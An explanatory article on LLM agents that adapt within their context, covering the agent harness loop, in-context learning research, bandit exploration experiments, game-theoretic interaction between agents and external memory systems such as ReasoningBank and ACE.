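# LLM agents that learn in context and the ecosystems they form

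## Background: language models, agents and games

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent is such a model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. Most agents in use in 2026 do not change internally while they work, but they still adapt, because each action depends on the text the model has received so far. Some of that text now comes from other agents, such as a comment on a piece of code, an offer in a negotiation or a post on a message board. The study of such agents draws on machine learning, which explains how a model's behaviour changes, and on game theory, which deals with situations where the result of one party's choice depends on what another party does.

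### Tokens, weights and context

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, its network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs. The probabilities depend on the weights, which are the numbers inside the network, usually billions of them, and on the context, which is all the text and other input available to the model when it produces its next output.

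Training sets a model's weights. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. The penalty for a poor prediction is the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the form of a conversation from example instructions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.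 Developers of agents commonly add reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test.

A language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, and only the context changes. If the context includes a note that a company writes its dates with the day first, the model will tend to write dates that way, and it will lose that tendency if someone deletes the note. This is in-context learning, in which information in the context changes the model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. Researchers still disagree about how the network does it. In-weight learning is a change in behaviour that comes from updating the weights. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that behaviour an agent acquired in one context may disappear when it starts work in another, unless someone carries the information across.

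### One turn of the agent's loop

When a developer asks a language model to fix a failing test for a discount function, the model alone can only answer with advice. To make the fix itself, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

The harness first assembles a context containing standing instructions, a list of available tools (open a file, edit a file, run the tests) and the developer's request. The model reads this context and produces a short piece of text, in an agreed format, requesting a test run. The harness recognises the format, runs the tests on the developer's computer and adds the output to the context. The output shows that, for a price of 100 and a discount of 10 per cent, the function returned 10 instead of the expected 90. This completes one cycle, and the model can now read the result.

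In the next cycle, the context includes the test result, and the model generates a tool call to read the file. The harness adds the file's contents to the context. The function multiplies the price by the discount, so the model generates calls to change the multiplier to one minus the discount and run the tests again. This time the tests pass. The model writes a closing message without a tool call, and the harness ends the loop.

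The model's weights did not change between the request and the repair. What the agent learned about the discount function is in the context, so a new session would start without it. Some harnesses save notes in an external memory, which is text or code kept outside the context that the harness can load into a later one.

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of deployed systems, describes agents in much the same way, as models with "scaffolding" for reasoning, planning, memory and tool use. The harness determines which actions are possible, which ones need a person's approval, and what stays in the context when a long task no longer fits. Two products built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently. One set of weights can also serve thousands of sessions at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the world's chips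 could run, counting each continuously running session as one agent. By that count, a thousand agents may all be copies of the same network with different contexts.

### How common agents are, and how often they meet

In a McKinsey survey conducted from May to June 2026, 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed flat at 22 per cent (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). These answers are self-reported, and "scaling" can mean many things. A more concrete figure comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. By its own count, it had about 30,000 agents working simultaneously in August 2026 on the internal platform that its researchers and engineers use most (CNA, *Anthropic says Claude now leads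 a quarter of work*).

It is harder to find out how often agents deal with one another. The best records come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Programmers and agents propose changes to a project there by opening pull requests, which others can review before the changes are accepted. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2,830,284 pull requests by agents between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. An AI reviewed 8.8 per cent of them, usually the same product that wrote the code, such as Copilot reviewing Copilot. Only 1.6 per cent of all the pull requests received a review from a different product, but the number that did rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third.

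The counts are lower bounds, because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb included only agents that leave a recognisable signature or use a vendor-controlled account. A smaller sample gives a much higher rate. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity). About 39 per cent received a review, and AI reviewers took part in nine out of ten of those, or roughly 35 per cent of the whole sample. Popular projects are more likely to have review tools, which probably explains part of the gap.

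Agents can also interact only briefly. Moltbook, a message board for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026, had reported 2,364,747 posts and 14,283,289 comments by 29 March, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Yet *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that, in a collection of 3.5 million comments from the board, 95 per cent responded directly to a post and only 5 per cent to another comment. An agent that comments on a post has still taken in another agent's output, but long exchanges, in which each agent adjusts to the other several times, seem to have been rare. Agents also rarely referred to each other's work in the pull requests studied in *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026). Of 2,010 references to agents' pull requests, agents made 88, and only four of those were to another agent's work.

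### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory has a standard way to describe two parties whose results depend on each other. Suppose two agents agree to swap data sets. Each can send a good one (cooperate) or a worthless one (defect), and neither can inspect what it receives until both have sent. The payoffs below are the usual ones in research on this game. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

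| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the strategy that earns it the most against a given strategy of its co-player, the other agent whose choices affect its results. If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection is therefore A's best response in either case, and the same reasoning holds for B.

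A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium of this game is for both players to defect, which earns each of them 1. The dilemma is that each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

When the game is repeated, a strategy becomes a rule that can take past moves into account. The best-known such rule is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Against tit for tat over ten rounds, a player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while a player who always cooperates earns 30. The best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when no punishment can follow, for a total of 32.

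If both players know the number of rounds, standard theory predicts that they will defect in every one. In a ten-round game, for example, both have reason to defect in the tenth round, so cooperating in the ninth cannot earn cooperation in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Players can sustain cooperation when they don't know which round will be the last. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and the co-player cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. Steady cooperation then has an expected payoff of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects from the start gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected payoff of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

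Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however large δ is, and there are many others in between. The theory identifies outcomes that no player has a reason to leave, but not which of them two particular players will reach. That depends partly on how the players learn.

### Learners that change together

Before LLMs, according to Ferrarotti and colleagues, multi-agent reinforcement learning was the main framework for studying how artificial agents learn from interaction. An agent of this kind starts with no knowledge of the task. It tries actions more or less at random and receives numerical rewards from the environment, and an algorithm changes its weights to make actions that brought high rewards more likely. This can work well for a single agent in a stable environment, given enough trials. With several agents, each agent's environment includes the others, so it changes as they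 learn. In the swap of data sets, an agent may find over its first thousand rounds that cooperation brings a reward close to 3. If the co-player meanwhile learns to exploit it, the reward for cooperating soon drops close to 0, and what the agent learned earlier no longer applies. This problem is called non-stationarity, and it can keep learners from settling on any strategy or leave them with a poor one.

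Ferrarotti and colleagues give a general description that also fits LLM agents. At each step *t*, every agent *i* has an internal state *h*ᵢ. The states of all *n* agents together determine the information *d*ᵢ that each agent receives from the rest, through an exchange function φ. The agent's learning function *f*ᵢ then combines this information with the agent's own observation of the environment, *e*ᵢ, to give its next state:

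*h*ᵢ(t+1) = *f*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ(t+1), *d*ᵢ(t+1)), where (*d*₁(t+1), …, *d*ₙ(t+1)) = φₜ(*h*₁(t), …, *h*ₙ(t))

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by changing their weights. When an LLM agent's weights are fixed, the part of its state that learning changes is most naturally the context. An LLM agent also has relevant knowledge in the first round, because its training text included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and a great deal about promises, threats and bargains. Its owner can state a goal in a sentence, whereas multi-agent reinforcement learning needs a carefully designed reward. A single message may be enough to change the agent's behaviour, and the change may last no longer than the context does.

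Ferrarotti and colleagues consider non-stationarity "less central" for LLM agents because their weights do not change. That may understate the problem. After ten rounds of defection have filled a co-player's context, its next move is likely to differ from its first, and it matters little to the other agent whether the change occurred in the weights or the context. Experience with the older kind of learner is thus an uncertain guide to LLM agents, which start with broad knowledge and adapt to one another within their contexts.

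## What it is to learn in context

The phrase "in-context learning" spread with the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues that introduced GPT-3, an early large language model. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), they used it to mean a model's ability to infer and perform a new task from its context alone, whether the context held a few examples or a plain-language instruction. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an outer loop, in which a model is trained on a wide range of tasks, and an inner loop, in which the trained model adapts to a particular task by using the examples in its context.

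This broad meaning covers several different abilities. Suppose a company sorts customers' messages into two queues, blue and green, and an agent has to choose the queue for a new message. If the context says "refund requests go to green", the agent only has to follow an instruction. If it includes a log showing that the same message went to green last week, the agent only has to look up a fact. If the example messages are labelled "positive" and "negative", the agent has to recognise a task it could already do, because its training text contained many reviews sorted by tone. But if the context holds thirty messages marked blue or green with no explanation, the agent has to work out the rule from the examples, such as that refund requests from abroad go to green.

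In the strict sense, only this last case is in-context learning. The model infers an unstated rule from the examples or results in its context and applies it to a new case. A simple check is to swap the two labels throughout the examples and ask about the same new message. The model's answer should change if it learned the rule from the examples, whereas a model that has only recognised a familiar task will keep sorting by tone.

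### Examples with wrong labels

Better accuracy after seeing examples does not prove that a model learned from them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice questions. Each model normally saw 16 examples before the question. Replacing the correct labels with random ones generally lowered accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Examples in which every label was wrong still gave better results than no examples at all.

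The examples must have helped in some other way. Min and colleagues found that they show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to format a reply. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points in most of their comparisons, so the kind of text mattered more than the correct pairing of texts and labels. The context caused the improvement, so it counts as in-context learning in the broad sense, but not in the strict sense, because the models did not get the rule from the examples.

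In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separately measured the two abilities, which they called task recognition and task learning. When the labels in a prompt are random, the model can rely only on task recognition. To isolate task learning, the researchers removed the instructions and replaced each label with an arbitrary number, letter or symbol, so that "positive" might become 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next. The model could then succeed only by learning from how the examples paired inputs with labels.

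On 16 datasets, task recognition worked even in the smallest models. Larger models and more examples hardly improved it, but both improved task learning. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary labels as with the normal ones. The results of Min and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to larger models, which make more use of the pairing of inputs with labels.

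Reversed labels are a harder test because the examples contradict what the model learned in training. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) swaps "positive" and "negative" in the examples and concludes in its subtitle that small models "cannot flip their labels". *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports severe difficulty with swapped yes and no labels, and much better results after training on the task has updated the weights. Yet in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned consistently altered labels on some tasks, so size is evidently not the only factor. An agent at a company where "priority 1" means the least urgent work may need more than a few examples to use the label correctly.

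Correct examples can also make a model less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of examples and gave each new input its correct answer. Accuracy could still fall substantially in sentiment classification, logical reasoning and word problems, especially with smaller models and harder tasks. So an agent's record of past work can mislead it even when every entry is correct.

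### The context as evidence about the task

One explanation, from Xie, Liang and colleagues' *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), covers both recognition and learning. It starts from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and form. A model that can tell from the first lines that it is reading short biographies will predict the rest better, so pre-training rewards the ability to identify the kind of document. The model can use the same ability on a list of examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the opening "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

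Xie and colleagues call the hidden feature that the examples share a concept. The model's prediction is an average over the concepts it knows, each weighted by how probable the context makes it:

p(output | context) = Σ p(output | concept, context) × p(concept | context)

The weights supply the prior, which is the probability of each concept before any evidence. Each new observation in the context raises the probability of the concepts that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others.

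Suppose an agent submits code changes to an unfamiliar reviewer, who follows one of two rules. Under rule A the reviewer accepts half of all changes, and under rule B nine in ten. The agent's training makes A much more likely at the start, with a prior of 0.9 against 0.1 for B. The odds of B are therefore 1 to 9. Every acceptance multiplies them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After *n* acceptances in a row, the probability of rule B is

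p(B) = 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ)

| Acceptances so far | Probability of rule B | Predicted chance of another acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

A rejection multiplies the odds of B by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so one rejection after eight acceptances would lower the probability of B from 0.92 to 0.71. The same arithmetic applies when the hidden rule is a co-player's strategy in a repeated game.

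The prior explains why wrong labels can do so little damage. If the texts and the list of answers already make a familiar task almost certain, a few wrong labels will not overturn it. A task with reversed labels starts with a very low prior, so it needs a lot of evidence, and if its prior is zero, no number of examples can help. In a related argument, *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) derives in-context learning from next-token training itself and ties a model's performance on any task to the tasks in its pre-training data.

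The proofs assume much simpler conditions than those of a commercial model. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions of a model that fits its training data perfectly approach the best possible as the number of examples grows without limit. The training data came from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between hidden states with fixed probabilities. The proof also assumes that the task in the prompt is among those in the training data and is distinct enough from the rest. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, also treated training data as a mixture of hidden tasks. They bounded the number of examples needed and concluded that the model identifies the task more than it learns it.

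Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the idea on real models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They used the fact that, when the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions must stay the same on average after it generates its own data. In the reviewer example, the predicted chance of another acceptance after four is 0.72. If the agent imagines that the fifth change is accepted, its prediction for the sixth rises to 0.77, and if it imagines a rejection, the prediction falls to 0.58. Weighted by the probabilities of the two imagined outcomes, these predictions average 0.72.

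In three experiments with simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not always satisfy this condition. They satisfied it over short runs of generated data, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The results rule out exact Bayesian inference in those models, which are now old, but Bayes' rule may still be a good approximation over the shorter runs, and an approximation would be enough for many purposes.

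### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Xie and colleagues say little about the computation that would produce such predictions. One candidate is gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting weights in training, which repeatedly changes a number in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its context without changing its own weights.

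The step takes place in attention, the part of the network that lets one token draw on others. The network computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token in the context. It compares each key with the query, then adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match. Ordinary attention first converts the matches into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention, the simplified form used in this result, omits that conversion.

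Suppose the context contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict *y* at *x* = 3. Gradient descent can fit a line *y* = *wx*, starting from *w* = 0. Take the error to be half the sum of the squared differences:

E(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

The slope of this error is (*w* − 2) × 1 + (2*w* − 4) × 2, which is −10 at *w* = 0. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The prediction at *x* = 3 is therefore 3.0.

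Linear attention can use the *x*-values as keys, the *y*-values as values and 3 as the query. The match with the first point is 3 × 1 = 3, and with the second 3 × 2 = 6. The weighted sum of the values is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplied by 0.1, a factor that the network's weights can supply, this also gives 3.0. The two results agree for any set of points, because both procedures compute 0.1 × (Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ) × *x*. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the points, so they would need a step size of 0.2 here.)

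The points lie on the line *y* = 2*x*, so the right answer is 6, and one step gets only halfway. A second step would give 4.5 and a third 5.25. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several layers of linear attention could match several steps, and could improve on plain gradient descent by adjusting the data between steps. The number *w* exists only implicitly, in what the network computes from this context, and is not one of the network's weights. A different set of points would produce a different *w*.

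A network that can do this may not learn to do it. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained small networks on thousands of randomly generated linear problems, and a network with a single layer of linear attention learned essentially the weights they had worked out by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2024) helps explain this result by proving that one step is the best solution available to this type of network. It also cites work by Akyürek and colleagues in which larger networks learned ridge regression, a standard method that is the Bayesian optimum for these problems. Gradient descent and Bayesian inference are not necessarily rival explanations, because on linear problems a network can reach the Bayesian answer by using an optimisation procedure.

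The evidence for large language models is much weaker. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. The order of the examples affected the two processes differently, and the processes changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues called the equivalence an open hypothesis.

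In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) have since proved a result about the standard building block of a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs. The block gives the same output for a question with its context as it would for the question alone with slightly different weights. The weights differ by a low-rank update, a change simple enough to describe with a few numbers. It is therefore reasonable to think of the context as a temporary change of weights. The proof does not show that the change is a good one, or that a large model finds it by gradient descent.

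### Learning from actions and rewards

In the experiments so far, the context contained questions with answers. An agent more often has a record of what it did and how well it turned out. Learning from such a record without changing the model's weights is called in-context reinforcement learning, a term that *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) traces to work by Laskin and colleagues in 2022. They trained their networks specifically for this, on data from other reinforcement learners. With an ordinary language model, the harness simply adds each action and its reward to the context and prompts the model for the next action.

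The agent sees the reward for the action it took but usually not for the ones it passed over, so its choices determine what it can learn. It has to divide its time between exploitation (taking the action that looks best so far) and exploration (trying others to find out more). Researchers study this trade-off with the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after the slot machine. The player repeatedly chooses among several arms, each with an unknown average reward. Regret measures how much more the player would have earned by always choosing the best arm.

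Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and both otherwise give 0. A player tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better arm gives 0 on its only trial and the worse arm gives 1. The better arm's average then stays at 0 while the worse arm's average stays above 0, so the player picks the worse arm forever.

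Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, found that GPT-4 made this kind of mistake. They gave it five buttons, one of which rewarded it 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. GPT-4 did 20 runs of 500 rounds with a basic prompt and a plain list of past results. In more than 60 per cent of those runs, it chose the best button only a handful of times and then never again. Only one of the many combinations of model and prompt led to satisfactory exploration. This was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and gave each button's average result instead of the list. Without the averages, the same combination failed. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not explore reliably with any prompt.

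These models struggled partly because they misread the history they were given. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a completed history of rewards from five arms and asked only which arm had done best. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, particularly when the history was long or the averages were close, whereas GPT-5-mini was right every time.

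Newer models still had difficulty when the best action depended on circumstances. In a task where the right action varied with the objects in a room, GPT-5.2 did significantly worse than a simple linear regression, which picked the right action about 70 per cent of the time even though the true relationship was not linear. The models were more useful for suggesting what to try. When asked to propose a short list of films to recommend, or possible titles for a scientific abstract, they gave a conventional bandit algorithm better options to choose from than the baselines did.

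*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated collecting evidence from interpreting it. One of four buttons showed red with probability 0.9 and the other three with probability 0.5, the same two probabilities as in the reviewer example. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then named the button they thought was different. An ideal player would be right 67.8 per cent of the time. Humans were right about 61 per cent of the time, and the best models did about as well.

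Longer reasoning before each answer helped the models mainly with interpretation. Averaged over eight models, it cut the loss from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from collecting poor evidence by only 3.0. Every model collected evidence less well than the human participants, though for one model the difference was not statistically significant. The ideal player in this task presses whichever available button currently looks most likely, so the models' weakness was that they did not base each press closely enough on what they had already seen, rather than that they explored too little.

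The names of the options can also interfere with learning. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose repeatedly among three fields, which yielded 75, 50 and 25. In the runs below, each field's yield stayed the same, so trying each one once was enough to identify the best. The researchers named the fields with random strings, or called them "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either correctly or with the top and bottom names swapped. The table gives regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best field, to 1, for always choosing the worst.

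| Model | Random names | Correct names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that ignores names, scored 0.15. The two 32-billion-parameter models mostly stayed with the field called "Highest", even though it was the worst, without finding out what the others would yield. Gemini was much less affected by the misleading field names, but its regret reached 0.56 in a clothing task when descriptive names pointed to the wrong item. The kind of background knowledge that helped Harris and Slivkins's models suggest good films misled the models in these tasks. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026, so frontier models may do better.

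Austin and colleagues also changed the yields to −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the fields stayed the same, so a conventional algorithm that considers only those differences would behave as before. The language models, however, explored substantially more and relied less on the names, probably because rewards in their training text are usually positive, so a negative number suggests that something better must be available. A task's designer can therefore change how much an agent explores by describing the results as costs instead of earnings.

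### Uneven updating on good and bad results

A model may also give unequal weight to good and bad results. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude 1.2 choose between pairs of slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. They then fitted a model from psychology to its choices. In this model, the player keeps an estimate *V* of what each machine is worth. After a reward *r*, it moves the estimate by a fraction of the surprise:

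V ← V + α₊(r − V) if r > V, and V ← V + α₋(r − V) if r < V

The best-fitting α for Claude 1.2 was 0.86 after good surprises and 0.08 after bad ones, whereas an even-handed learner would have the same α for both. If the model estimated a machine's value at 25 cents, a win would raise that estimate to about 46 cents, and a loss would lower it only to 23.

These rates would make a bad machine look much better than it is. A machine that pays a quarter of the time is worth 12.5 cents a play, but the player's estimate would eventually average about 39 cents. For a machine that pays three-quarters of the time, the true value is 37.5 cents and the estimate would average about 48. The machines would seem to differ by 9 cents instead of 25, so the player would have less reason to switch. When wins are rare, the same rates can widen the difference. For machines that pay 10 and 40 per cent of the time,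 it would grow slightly, from 15 cents to about 17. This agrees with earlier simulations, cited by Schubert and colleagues, in which optimistic updating was the best policy when rewards were scarce.

When the context also gave the result of the machine that Claude had not chosen, Claude learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. For both machines, it learned more readily from results that supported its choice. This asymmetry disappeared when the prompt said that someone else had made the choice. Schubert and colleagues found asymmetric updating in seven other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, and earlier experiments had found similar patterns in people.

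All of these models are old, and those in use in 2026 may behave differently. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that the direction of a related bias differs between developers. Of 16 models that judged the probability of good and bad outcomes, 14 leaned towards the good ones, while two Anthropic models, a version of Opus and one of Sonnet, leaned towards the bad. But the benchmark measures forecasts, not how a model revises them after a result. In the experiments of Austin and colleagues, a negative reward made models more likely to try something else, whereas Schubert and colleagues, who included losses of a point in some of their tasks, still found that gains on the chosen machine counted for more. The two groups used different models and measured different things, so settling the matter would require a direct comparison on current models.

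### Whether this counts as learning

When an LLM reads its context, its weights stay fixed but its activations change, which are the intermediate numbers that the network computes. Some people object to calling this "learning" because the weights stay fixed, and say the model only computes an answer from a longer input. The usual reply is that learning requires some state that changes with experience, and that this state need not be the weights. Training does not alter the computer chip either, but we still call it learning. People can also hold something in mind for half a minute through brain activity that soon fades, and most people would say they had learned it for that time.

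This objection is mainly about what to count as the learner. The file of weights learns nothing in use, but the whole agent, including its context, plainly can. In Schubert and colleagues' task, Claude 1.2 missed out on an average of 9 cents per choice at the start and 5 cents at the end, and only the record of results in its context had changed.

A harder objection to answer is that the model selects a task it learned in training and acquires nothing new. Min and colleagues' results with wrong labels support this objection, as does the theory of Wies and colleagues. The results with arbitrary labels count against it, because training could not have taught the model that 0 would mean "positive" in a particular prompt. But Pan and colleagues concede that this might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model connects the pattern to a concept from its training. Matching symbols to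 categories is a task that could have appeared many times in that training.

Selection can still be learning in an ordinary sense. A doctor who diagnoses a patient with a known disease learns something about the patient, though nothing new about medicine. It remains unclear how far a model can go beyond the tasks in its training, and this is difficult to test when developers do not publish the training text. In practice, an agent is likely to adapt quickly to a situation that resembles something in its training, and slowly or not at all to one that contradicts it.

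## Memory that outlasts one context

An agent can carry a lesson into a later context only if the harness saves it in external memory and loads it again. Most systems that do this follow the same loop:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the harness records its actions and their results.
2. A test, a person or a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. A language model writes down what to repeat or avoid next time.
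4. The harness stores this lesson.
5. When a new task arrives, the harness looks for stored lessons that seem relevant and adds them to the context.
6. The agent attempts the new task with the lessons in view, and the loop starts again.

The last step relies on ordinary in-context learning, so the model may ignore a lesson, misread it or follow it too closely, as it may with any other text in its context.

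### Records, lessons and code

Agents save three main kinds of material: records of events, written lessons and reusable code. Suppose an agent has to unpack a supplier's data files every week. A record of events, often called a trajectory, would list every command it tried and every error it got. A written lesson might be "this supplier's archives contain a second archive inside the first". Reusable code would be a script that unpacks both. The record keeps all the detail but is long, and the next agent has to work out what matters in it. The lesson is short and may apply to other suppliers, but it loses any detail the model left out. The script does the job exactly but may fail if the supplier changes the format.

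Each kind has an early example from 2023. Generative Agents kept a stream of events, Reflexion wrote notes about its failures, and Voyager built a library of skills written as programs. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) places all three in a line of work that gives a model with fixed weights a memory it edits itself. Many later systems focus on written lessons.

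### ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory for agents that browse websites and repair software. After each task, the agent's own model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The model then writes up to three lessons, drawing strategies to repeat from successes and mistakes to avoid from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The harness adds the new lessons to the memory without changing the old ones.

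To find lessons for a new task, the harness converts the user's request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the past request with the closest embedding and adds the lessons from that task to the agent's instructions.

The main test was WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with an agent without memory and with Synapse, an earlier system that retrieves the records themselves. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

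| Model | No memory | Synapse | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank uses extra tokens to judge attempts and write lessons, but the agent also needed fewer steps per task, so total use rose by only 4.3 per cent, from about 50,800 tokens per task to 53,100. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 57.4 per cent with ReasoningBank and 54.0 per cent without memory.

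Lessons from failures contributed to the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5 per cent of the shopping tasks with lessons from successes alone and 49.7 per cent with lessons from both successes and failures. The model judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7 per cent of the time, but simulated judges with accuracies from 70 to 90 per cent led to similar results.

### One lesson in three runs

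In one of the shopping tasks, a user wanted the date of their first purchase. The agent without memory looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the wrong date, while the agent with ReasoningBank opened the full order history and found the right one. The three invented runs below show how an agent could learn such a lesson and what might happen to it.

In the first run, the agent opens the user's account page, finds a table headed "Recent Orders" and answers with the earliest date in it. The judging model marks the attempt as a failure because the record shows that the agent never opened the full history. The model then writes a lesson: "The table of recent orders is incomplete. For questions about the earliest order or about totals, open the full order history."

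The second run takes place a week later, in a new context. The user asks how much they spent at the shop in 2023. This request resembles the first, so the harness loads the lesson. The agent goes straight to the full history, adds up the orders and gives the right total.

In the third run, the user asks whether their latest order has shipped. The harness loads the lesson again because the request is also about orders. As written, the lesson does not apply, and the agent can use the recent table. But suppose a model has since tidied the memory and shortened the lesson to "Always open the full order history". The agent may then page through years of orders and might report on the wrong one. The original lesson was correct, but the shorter version omits the condition for using it.

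### Agentic Context Engineering

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a system designed to prevent this kind of loss. ACE's context holds a "playbook" of many short items, such as strategies, common mistakes and pieces of code. One model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and points out which items helped or misled it. The Reflector draws lessons from the record of the attempt, and the Curator turns those lessons into a few new items. Ordinary software then adds the new items to the playbook, updates a count of how often each item helped or harmed, and removes near-duplicates, so the model never has to rewrite the whole playbook.

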